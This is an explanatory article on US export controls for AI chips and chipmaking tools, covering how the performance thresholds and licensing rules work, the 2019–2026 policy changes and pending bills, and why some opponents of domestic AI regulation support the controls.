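# Support for AI chip export controls among opponents of AI regulation

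## What do the chip controls restrict, and what do deregulatory advocates oppose?

United States export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require companies to get a government licence before selling certain advanced processors, or the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. Within the United States, a company can train an AI model of any size and release it to the public without federal permission, although the government applied export controls to one American model in 2026.

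Deregulatory advocates, meaning people and organisations who oppose new AI-specific rules at home or want federal law to block state ones, disagree about chip export controls. Many want the export licence requirements kept or made stricter, while others see them as more government interference. The first group's support for licences needs explaining, given their opposition to other AI rules, because a licence requirement is about the heaviest burden a government can put on a product short of banning it.

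### Chips and the machines that make them

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Developers use them to train models on vast amounts of data and to run the finished models to answer users, which is called inference. Both need a great deal of processing power, or compute, and a developer who wants more of it mostly has to buy or rent more chips.

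Few firms can supply advanced AI chips. American companies control the design, as Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC leads in production and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the chipmaking tools. The supply chain is narrowest at lithography, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on a chip. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can use it. Older deep-ultraviolet machines can still make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times, but that is slower and spoils more of the output.

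Controls on chipmaking tools matter because a ban on selling chips would achieve little if China could make its own. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, judged that the tool controls had held China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, at the "7-nanometre" generation of manufacturing. He notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia's last chip of that generation was the A100, released in 2020.

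### How a control works

The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the President restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods and technology, and whether a listed item needs a licence depends on why BIS controls it and where it is going.

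Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from 2024. Nvidia first checks the chip, whose performance puts it in entry 3A090 of the US control list. It then checks the destination. China belongs to a group of arms-embargoed countries that face the strictest rules on such chips. Nvidia must also check the buyer against the Entity List, a register of foreign firms and people that Washington regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy. The Entity List identifies parties by name, and those names can change. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold its Honor business to a state-backed consortium in 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

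The controls cover how a chip will be used as well as who will use it. A chip too weak for entry 3A090 can still need a licence if the exporter knows, or has reason to believe, that the buyer will put it in a supercomputer in China. BIS can settle the matter by telling the company in writing that a given sale is restricted. *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued for such a letter on the grounds that Chinese firms had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip. To stay under the supercomputer threshold, the firms would have had to spread the chips over some 500 data centres with fewer than about 2,700 in each, which nobody building an AI cluster would choose to do.

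If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which often consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The outcome depends largely on the review policy for that kind of item. Officials almost always refuse a licence under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application.

Two further rules extend the controls beyond goods shipped from the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment, such as Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan. The "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national within the United States as an export to that person's country, so a laboratory in California may need a licence to do so. *AI Export Controls*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, identifies universities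 as having the most at stake, because foreign students earn a large share of American graduate degrees in computing.

McGuire observed that, as of December 2025, the controls let Chinese companies rent American AI chips over the internet but not own them.

BIS can also act quickly, because the 2018 act exempts its rules from the notice, public comment and delay normally required before a federal regulation takes effect. When BIS changed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it also declared the new rule exempt from President Trump's own 2025 deregulation order, which tells agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for each one they add. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) justifies the exemption on the ground that the rule's main direct benefit is to national security.

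### The performance threshold

Whether a data-centre chip falls under entry 3A090 depends mainly on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count that step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the inputs to the multiplication. The result is therefore the manufacturer's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The main threshold is 4,800.

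For the H100, the chip that trained many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That is not the number to use. A footnote on Nvidia's data sheet explains that the figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and that the rate without it is half as high. The rule counts only the rate without the shortcut. So:

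H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit rate gives the same score, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long (989.5 × 16). The rule multiplies by bit length so that a company cannot get under the threshold by quoting a chip's speed in a different number format. The H200 has the same processor and the same score, but more and faster memory.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with the thresholds in view. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts its 8-bit rate at 296 trillion operations per second:

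H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU* reports the same TPP of 2,368. It labels the 296 as a 16-bit figure, but 296 has to be multiplied by 8 bits, not 16, to give 2,368.

The H20's score of 2,368 is under half of the 4,800 threshold, but the chip only narrowly avoided the entry's lower thresholds. These also use "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from assembling banned computing power out of many small, dense chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. A second category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is 2.90, according to Tom's Hardware's figures, so it falls outside the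 second category by 32 points of TPP on the first test and 0.3 of density on the second.

A known weakness of TPP is that it counts a 4-bit operation as exactly half an 8-bit operation, regardless of how the chip is used. The Institute for Progress warned that this can mislead comparisons between chip generations, because developers in late 2025 still did little training at 4 bits and so benefited little from the newest chips' speed in that format. TPP also does not measure how fast data moves between a chip and its memory, which often matters more for inference. The institute calculated that the H20 was about 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference.

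### The rules from 2019 to January 2026

The first important restriction on chipmaking tools came in 2019, when the Netherlands, under pressure from the first Trump administration, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List that year. In 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule so that a factory anywhere needed a licence to make chips for Huawei with American technology or equipment.

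In October 2022 the Biden administration expanded its export controls from named companies to a class of goods for all of China. The new rules barred exports of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or more so, along with tools for Chinese factories that made advanced chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the chip limits were based on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. To stay technically within the rules, Nvidia cut the chip-to-chip link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

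BIS closed that route in October 2023 by rewriting entry 3A090 to use the test based on TPP and performance density. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the changes. Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023.

In December 2024, new rules added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to the export controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes this as widening chip controls that already covered all of China. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools and added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List.

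The widest chip control was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its final days in January 2025. It let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely, barred sales to China, Russia and other arms-embargoed states, and set quotas for all other countries. In the countries with quotas, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and each country could import 50,000 in total between 2025 and 2027. The rule also controlled model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, for the most advanced American models whose developers keep the weights private. It did not cover open-weight models, whose weights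 anyone can download. The Trump administration rescinded the rule, including the control on weights, in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

The administration's position on China remained unsettled after that. In April 2025 it had told Nvidia that H20 sales there needed a licence, citing the same concern about supercomputers that the Institute for Progress had raised. In July it reversed that decision, and in August it approved the sales on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

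On December 8, 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, this time for a 25 percent payment. By TPP the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20. A BIS rule of January 15, 2026 moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. More powerful chips, such as those of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, stayed under the presumption of denial. The exporter has a good deal to certify:

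- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and production for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what the company has shipped to users in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave.

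Khawam estimates half of American sales at nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, roughly twice what he expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

The payment is legally awkward because the 2018 act forbids any fee "in connection with" an export licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration therefore collects it as an import tariff. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for laboratory testing, where a 25 percent tariff is charged on arrival, and then go on to China. The Congressional Research Service calls it debatable whether the tariff law allows this. The exemptions do not help the government's case, because chips imported for American data centres, research, start-ups or public agencies are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly, and perhaps only, on chips bound for abroad. Some members of Congress objected to the sales themselves,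 and within a week of the rule a House committee approved a bill to let Congress block them.

### What deregulatory advocates oppose

The deregulatory position on AI at home is based on "permissionless innovation", a phrase the policy analyst Adam Thierer did much to popularise. Its supporters think people should be free by default to build and release new technologies, and that the government should deal with harms after they appear. Supporters of the opposing, precautionary view think a developer should have to show that a product is acceptably safe before releasing it to the public.

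Lawyers draw the same contrast with the terms *ex ante* and *ex post*. Ex ante regulation requires approval or precautions before an activity begins. A licence is the clearest example. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was milder. It didn't require a licence, but it would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. Deregulatory advocates fought both ideas. They prefer ex post remedies, such as lawsuits by people who are harmed and penalties for companies that break the law.

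They also object on practical grounds. They argue that nobody can list every use of a general technology in advance, so a regulator who must approve it beforehand will block good uses along with bad ones and never find out what was lost. Approval also takes time and requires legal spending that large companies can afford but new ones often cannot. The American Action Forum similarly objected to a bill that would have let BIS license exports of AI systems, saying that several agencies would have to sign off and that the wait could slow research on models still in development.

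Most deregulatory advocates therefore see AI as already subject to law. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and consumer-protection, civil-rights and product-liability law already apply to companies that use AI. These advocates think Congress should add a new rule only where someone can identify a harm that existing laws miss.

Many of these advocates also want pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, because a developer that sells nationwide would otherwise face up to fifty sets of requirements and in practice have to follow the strictest. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, three days after announcing the H200 sales, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

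By these definitions, a chip licence is a very pure form of ex ante regulation. The seller must ask permission first, officials may refuse even if no harm has occurred, and since January 2026 even permitted sales to China have required outside testing, supply figures and customer vetting. A domestic rule that placed similar requirements on releasing an AI model would be close to what deregulatory advocates most want to prevent. However, many of them concede that prior restraint can be justified where a harm would be extreme and irreversible, so their position does allow for some such rules.

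## Which opponents of AI regulation support the controls?

Many advocates of deregulation support chip controls, though most support only limited controls. Nearly all the prominent ones who have taken a clear position would keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. They disagree about slightly older chips, such as the H200, and about whether Congress should take the decision away from the President.

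Many of the strongest supporters of chip controls never opposed AI regulation. At a hearing on December 3, 2026, for example, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that she wanted to rein in AI development. She also said that she had not met a single American, whatever their view of AI regulation, who wanted China's military to have American AI (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). So we can infer very little about someone's view of domestic rules from a speech in favour of chip controls. To count someone as an opponent of regulation who supports the controls, we need a statement or vote from them on each issue.

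### Positions in Washington and the industry

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the policy analyst Dean Ball helped draft, is the clearest official example of opposing AI regulation while supporting the chip controls. The plan calls for agencies to remove rules that slow AI down and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding. It also calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and new controls on components of chipmaking tools. It describes denying computing power to adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security".

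Three conservative groups quoted that line back to House Republican leaders in an August 2026 letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). The foundation, American Compass and Heritage Action all asked for tighter controls on both chips and tools. The letter is good evidence that conservatives want chip controls, but only weak evidence that advocates of deregulation do, because it doesn't mention domestic AI rules and American Compass argues for more government direction of the economy in general.

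The Action Plan did not rule out selling older chips, and some administration officials wanted to sell them. Eight days before the plan came out, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told CNBC that the United States should not sell China its best chips. In the same interview, which Lowe reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025), he called the H20 "deprecated" and argued for taking market share from Huawei. Sacks firmly favors deregulation at home, and in December 2025 he publicly argued for a single federal rulebook in place of state AI laws.

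His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan put more weight on sales. Krishnan told a conference in September 2025 that he measured American success against China by market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. By that measure, Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies count in America's favor.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told the same conference that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". But Amodei does not advocate deregulation. Three months earlier he had opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for federal transparency rules. OpenAI is a better example of a company that supported both deregulation and export controls. Its March 2025 submission to the government on the Action Plan asked for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. It also proposed keeping China in the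 barred tier of Biden's diffusion rule while making it easier for friendlier countries to buy chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed both AI regulation and chip export controls. In December 2025 he told reporters that state-by-state regulation would bring the AI industry to a halt, and he attacked a bill that would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. He was milder a year later in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He argued that America does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and he promised to comply with whatever policy the government chose.

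Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was the main Senate champion of the ban on state AI laws. Axios reported that in September 2025 he put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety, a week after introducing a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary relief from federal regulations. His view of chip sales is less clear. He criticised the diffusion rule in May 2025, but that rule mainly added limits on countries other than China.

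Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended the ban on state AI laws in June 2025. In November 2026 he told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

| Who | New AI rules at home | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Opposes (July 2025) | Supports controls, and wants more on tools (July 2025) |
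| Mike Johnson | Opposes state rules (June 2025) | Supports limits (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | Opposes state rules (March 2025) | Supports controls (March 2025) |
| Brian Mast | Probably opposes state rules: voted for a budget bill that included the ban on them (May 2025) | Supports controls: sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House (December 2025) |
| Donald Trump | Opposes state rules: signed the order against them (December 2025) | Mixed: allows the H200 but not Blackwell (December 2025) |
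| David Sacks | Opposes state rules (December 2025) | Mixed: would sell older chips but not the best (July 2025) |
| Ted Cruz | Opposes (September 2025) | Unclear: criticised the diffusion rule (May 2025) |
| Jensen Huang | Opposes state rules (December 2025) | Opposed giving American buyers priority (December 2025) |
| Jim Banks | Unclear: voted to drop the ban on state rules (July 2025) | Supports controls: sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate (April 2026) |
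| Tom Cotton | Unclear: same vote (July 2025) | Supports controls (November 2026) |
| Tim Scott | Unclear: same vote (July 2025) | Supports controls (December 2026) |
| Dario Amodei | Supports some (June 2025) | Supports controls (September 2025) |
| Elizabeth Warren | Supports (December 2026) | Supports controls (December 2026) |

Only the Action Plan, Johnson and OpenAI clearly oppose domestic rules and support export controls, and Mast probably does too. Trump and Sacks hold a weaker version of this position. They would still refuse to sell China the newest generation of chips, but they would sell it the previous one. Even that restriction is strict by the standards deregulatory advocates apply at home. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, said something similar at the Axios event, where she argued that the most advanced chips should stay under control but American technology should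 spread. These people mainly disagree about how far below the best chip the controls should reach.

The opponents of AI regulation who support chip export controls are mostly Republican officials and AI developers. Libertarian critics of AI regulation tend to distrust the controls as well.

### Tools as against chips

Someone can support selling chips to China but oppose selling it the machines that make them. The market-share argument (that American chip sales keep rivals dependent and deny revenue to Chinese chipmakers) almost requires this position. If the point of selling the H20 is to take customers from Huawei, it makes no sense to help Huawei's suppliers build better factories. Controls on these machines therefore probably divide deregulatory advocates less than controls on chips do.

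In the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the main bill on chipmaking tools drew more opposition than the main bill on chip sales, with eight votes against it compared with two. But the tools bill also affects allies, because the most important toolmakers are Dutch and Japanese, and a member could vote against it to avoid a fight with the Netherlands. The vote counts don't show whether members had that motive or wanted to sell China more machines.

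### The four bills

Most of the current controls are BIS rules, and BIS can change them quickly, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. Four bills would put more of the policy into law.

*S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the hawkish foreign-policy lobby group FDD Action, describes the Senate version of the bill. The bill would write into law the existing ban on sending the most capable chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to China and other adversaries. For advanced chips below that level, the Commerce Department would have to certify, among other things, that a sale would not reduce supply for American customers. It would then have to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting the licence.

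The bill would also loosen some controls by giving trusted American companies a faster route for exporting chips to allies. A member of Congress who disliked the diffusion rule's quotas could therefore vote for AI OVERWATCH and see it as a partial relaxation. The House committee approved its version 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, six days after the new H200 rule.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The committee's version would require advanced chips to carry technology that verifies their location. It is the bill that looks most like a domestic product mandate, since it sets what a product must be able to do before the manufacturer can ship it. The committee passed it 42 to 0 on March 26.

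The MATCH Act would press allied governments to match American export controls on chipmaking tools, so that Chinese factories could not buy from Dutch or Japanese companies the tools that American companies may not sell them. The committee passed it 36 to 8 on April 22.

The Remote Access Security Act deals with chip rental, the gap McGuire pointed out in late 2025. It would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026.

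### Where the sponsors stand on state AI laws

Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and sponsored AI OVERWATCH in the House. Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads the bill in the Senate with Warren. Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, cosponsors the bill and introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate. If all three advocated deregulation, the premise that many people oppose AI regulation but support chip export controls would look very strong.

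There is little evidence of where Banks and Cotton stand on pre-emption. Both voted in July 2025 to strike the ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, but so did every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Even Cruz, who supports pre-emption, voted to strike the ban after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, fell apart and the ban had clearly lost. The vote therefore doesn't show what Banks or Cotton would do with a better-drafted bill.

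Mast's record points the other way, but it is not much stronger evidence. In May 2025 he voted for the House version of the budget bill, which contained the ban. The bill was more than a thousand pages long and also covered taxes, Medicaid and border security. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who also voted for it, later said she hadn't known it contained the AI ban.

The 99 to 1 vote shows that pre-emption, at least in the form proposed in 2025, could not hold even the Senate's Republican majority together. By contrast, most members of both parties have supported chip controls. The coalition behind the four bills therefore can't be mainly deregulatory, and every committee vote for them includes many Democrats who want more AI regulation.

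### From the July defence bill to the December hearing

Supporters of the bills attached them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure in it has a far better chance of becoming law than a standalone bill.

In July 2026 Senate leaders put AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH into the manager's amendment, a package of changes agreed by the senators in charge of a bill. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks republished on his website, said that the amendment shortened the ban on selling the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, and that the administration had not taken a public position on the bills. Beijing objected within days, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

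The defence bill then stalled. Senate Democrats had voted on July 14 against starting debate on it, because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

In November Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner. US authorities suspect the former executive of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Huang says he did not believe she was one and gave her no confidential information. Reuters reported on November 13 that lawmakers were pressing for all four chip bills and that Johnson saw a consensus developing in Congress. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, saying its board had heard from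 senior levels of the US government and was confident that he posed no security risk.

The push for tighter controls continued after Huang's return. The next day, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described Republican support for them as possibly large enough to override a presidential veto. That matters because Trump has stood by Huang. Huang told senators that Trump telephoned him twice while he was out of the job, according to Mollman and Feldman in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation of Nvidia should be tough but "concise", PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

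Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The sponsors needed only his approval, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. Opening the hearing with Huang that morning, Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", and asked whether American companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". A Republican committee chairman would probably not ask that about the release of a chatbot. Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

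Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) gives the negotiated terms:

- AI OVERWATCH would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It now also covers Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad, the subject of the Remote Access Security Act.
- Chip Security would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
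- MATCH would give allies 150 days to align their controls. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier draft had banned servicing outright.

If the package became law in December 2026, the 18 months would end in mid-2028, while Trump was still in office, and the decision would return to him unless Congress renewed the ban.

On December 5, before Congress had voted on the final package, Banks urged senators to pass it without delay. He claimed that more than 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. In the survey he was referring to, 57 percent supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). His figure came from a broader question, on which 64 percent put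 preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI ahead of letting American firms sell abroad.

### Who gains from scarce chips

Chip controls shift money between American companies. Firms that sell chips want as many customers as possible, including Chinese ones. When fewer firms can buy chips, the remaining buyers wait less and may pay less. AI developers also gain if their Chinese competitors have less computing power.

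The 2025 fight over the GAIN AI Act split the industry roughly along these lines. Banks's bill, which Warren supported, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate added it to that year's defence bill in October. Nvidia, which stood to make up to $50 billion a year from AI chip sales in China, fought it hard and told Republicans that the idea came from "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, backed the bill.

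With White House support, Nvidia got the measure out of the final defence bill in December 2025. Faisal reports that Banks reminded Huang of this at the 2026 hearing, saying that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against him. Republican leaders also tried and failed to put pre-emption of state AI laws into the same bill. Trump then pursued both chip exports and pre-emption without Congress, through the H200 sales and his order against state AI laws.

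Companies' positions mostly match their commercial interests. OpenAI gains from fewer rules at home and fewer chips for Chinese rivals, and in 2025 it asked for both. Nvidia opposes state laws that could slow its customers and limits on whom it can sell to, since both could hurt its business. Either company could hold its positions without a general theory of regulation. Amodei is a partial exception. He asked for rules that would bind his own company, Anthropic, although his view on chip sales suits it commercially.

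The same reasoning explains why the industry lobbies differently on each bill, as the July report on Banks's website observed. MATCH would hurt the toolmakers most. Faisal puts China's share of ASML's revenue at about 20 percent for 2026. Nvidia might benefit from MATCH, because Huawei can't compete well without better factories. The Chip Security Act would add costs for Nvidia, but the company has begun to build the required capability anyway. In late November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

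The coalition behind the bills resembles what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported the ban because it brought them customers. In this case, national-security hawks and people who worry about AI safety make the public case, and some large chip buyers profit. Yandle argued that such a coalition is more durable than either half alone. The buyers' profit doesn't show that the people making the public case are wrong or insincere.

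Interest is a much weaker explanation of politicians' positions. Banks kept pushing after an expensive campaign to stop him. Nvidia's interests also changed little between December 2025, when it defeated the GAIN AI Act, and December 2026, when Scott approved three broader bills. If anything, it had less to lose by then. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had still made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from weaker chips. But being seen on Nvidia's side had become more politically damaging.

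## What reasons do the supporters give?

Supporters of chip controls give five main arguments, which concern defence, the reach of American courts, the small number of firms that make chipmaking tools, the American lead in compute, and political liberty. Commercial interest explains much of what companies want, but an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. Speeches tend to combine these arguments, which rest on different premises. The one about toolmakers doesn't support controls on chips.

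### Defence is a duty of even a minimal state

People who want government to do very little usually still want it to defend the country. Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), called protection from "the violence and invasion of other independent societies" the first duty of the sovereign. He criticised trade restrictions, but argued in Book IV, Chapter 2 that a country generally gains by putting some burden on foreign competitors where it needs an industry for its defence.

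Smith's example was the Navigation Act, a seventeenth-century law that reserved much of England's shipping trade for English ships. He thought Britain's defence depended heavily on how many sailors and ships it had. He acknowledged that the law also made Britain pay more for imports and earn less from exports. Foreign merchants who could not bring goods to Britain had less reason to come and buy there, because they would have to arrive with empty holds. Smith accepted this because, he wrote, defence "is of much more importance than opulence".

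He also praised the law for weakening a rival. Its makers may have acted out of hatred of the Dutch, he wrote, but they aimed at what careful policy would have chosen anyway, "the diminution of the naval power of Holland". This is the part of Smith's case closest to chip controls, which Washington also designed to hold a rival back. Applied to chips, the argument has three premises:

1. A government's first duty is to protect its people from foreign attack.
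2. It may restrict trade where the gain in security outweighs the loss of wealth.
3. Selling China advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, would strengthen its armed forces enough to outweigh what Americans earn from the sales.

Deregulatory advocates can accept the first two without changing their minds about rules at home, so the dispute is over the third. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* makes the usual case for the third, which is that AI increasingly shapes military power and cyber capabilities, and that access to compute largely determines how fast AI improves.

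Free-market organisations accepted a national security exception to free trade long before the current fight. The American Institute for Economic Research wrote in *A Free, Prosperous, and Secure America* (2024) that free traders have always recognised genuine national security concerns. In *Free trade vs national security* (2024), the Institute of Economic Affairs in London urged governments to keep security limits on trade as small as possible but to err on the side of caution with dual-use goods. The Institute for Policy Innovation cited Adam Smith in *Friendshoring* to support the American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but was wary of the subsidies for chip factories that Congress passed in 2022.

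In the Washington Examiner's *When 'national security' becomes an excuse for big government* (2026), Joel Griffith of the conservative Advancing American Freedom Foundation attacked tariffs, subsidies and government stakes in companies, which officials had defended on security grounds. But he thought even a strict free trader could accept export controls on advanced chips and on AI systems with clear military uses. "They restrict what we sell to adversaries, not what we buy from allies," he wrote. He also called it incoherent to let sensitive technology go abroad as long as the government takes a cut, as it does with Nvidia's H200 chip.

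Griffith's distinction matters because Smith's exception concerned imports and shipping. The Navigation Act put no burden on foreign ships that came to buy British goods. Later in the same book, *Of Systems of Political Economy*, Smith criticised the policy of discouraging exports of the "instruments of trade" so that British workmen could undersell foreign ones. A ban on exporting chipmaking tools closely resembles that policy. The two differ in purpose, so a supporter who cites Smith has to show that the ban serves security and not just American market share.

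In one respect, export controls are easier for a free trader to accept than tariffs. A tariff protects the domestic industry that lobbied for it, whereas an export control reduces the domestic industry's sales. Nvidia's strong opposition to the controls suggests that they aren't protectionism on its behalf, though American buyers of scarce chips do gain. Free traders also have fewer alternatives to export controls than to import barriers. A Hoover Institution essay on free trade suggests stockpiling goods that are crucial for defence instead of restricting imports, but a stockpile only protects a country's own supply and doesn't keep the goods from a rival.

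Someone can accept the defence exception to free trade and still not know whether to restrict a particular chip. The Daily Economy's *The National-Security Exception to Free Trade Is Real. So Are Its Tradeoffs* takes the H200 as an example. Chinese developers could use it to train better models, but sales to China could help Nvidia make chips more efficiently, and China's dependence on Nvidia's chips could slow its own chip industry. The writer, a free trader, admits to having no idea which side is right.

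### Courts can reach an American company but not a foreign army

The case for ex post regulation at home depends on courts having power over whoever caused the harm. An American company knows that a court can make it pay, so it has a reason to be careful even if no regulator has to approve its product.

The threat of liability gives the People's Liberation Army no reason to be careful, because American law protects foreign states from most lawsuits and a court would struggle to collect damages from China even if it awarded them. After an attack, the United States could respond only with measures such as sanctions or force. Adam Smith made a similar division in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, where he assigned defence against other societies to the military and disputes between members of the same society to the courts.

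The case for export controls is therefore that if American law can do little after the harm, it has to act by the time of the sale, the last point at which it has power over the exporter. Of the five arguments, this one fits the deregulatory view best, because the same principle supports relying on lawsuits at home and requiring licences for exports. It applies equally to missile parts, so it doesn't require a special theory of AI.

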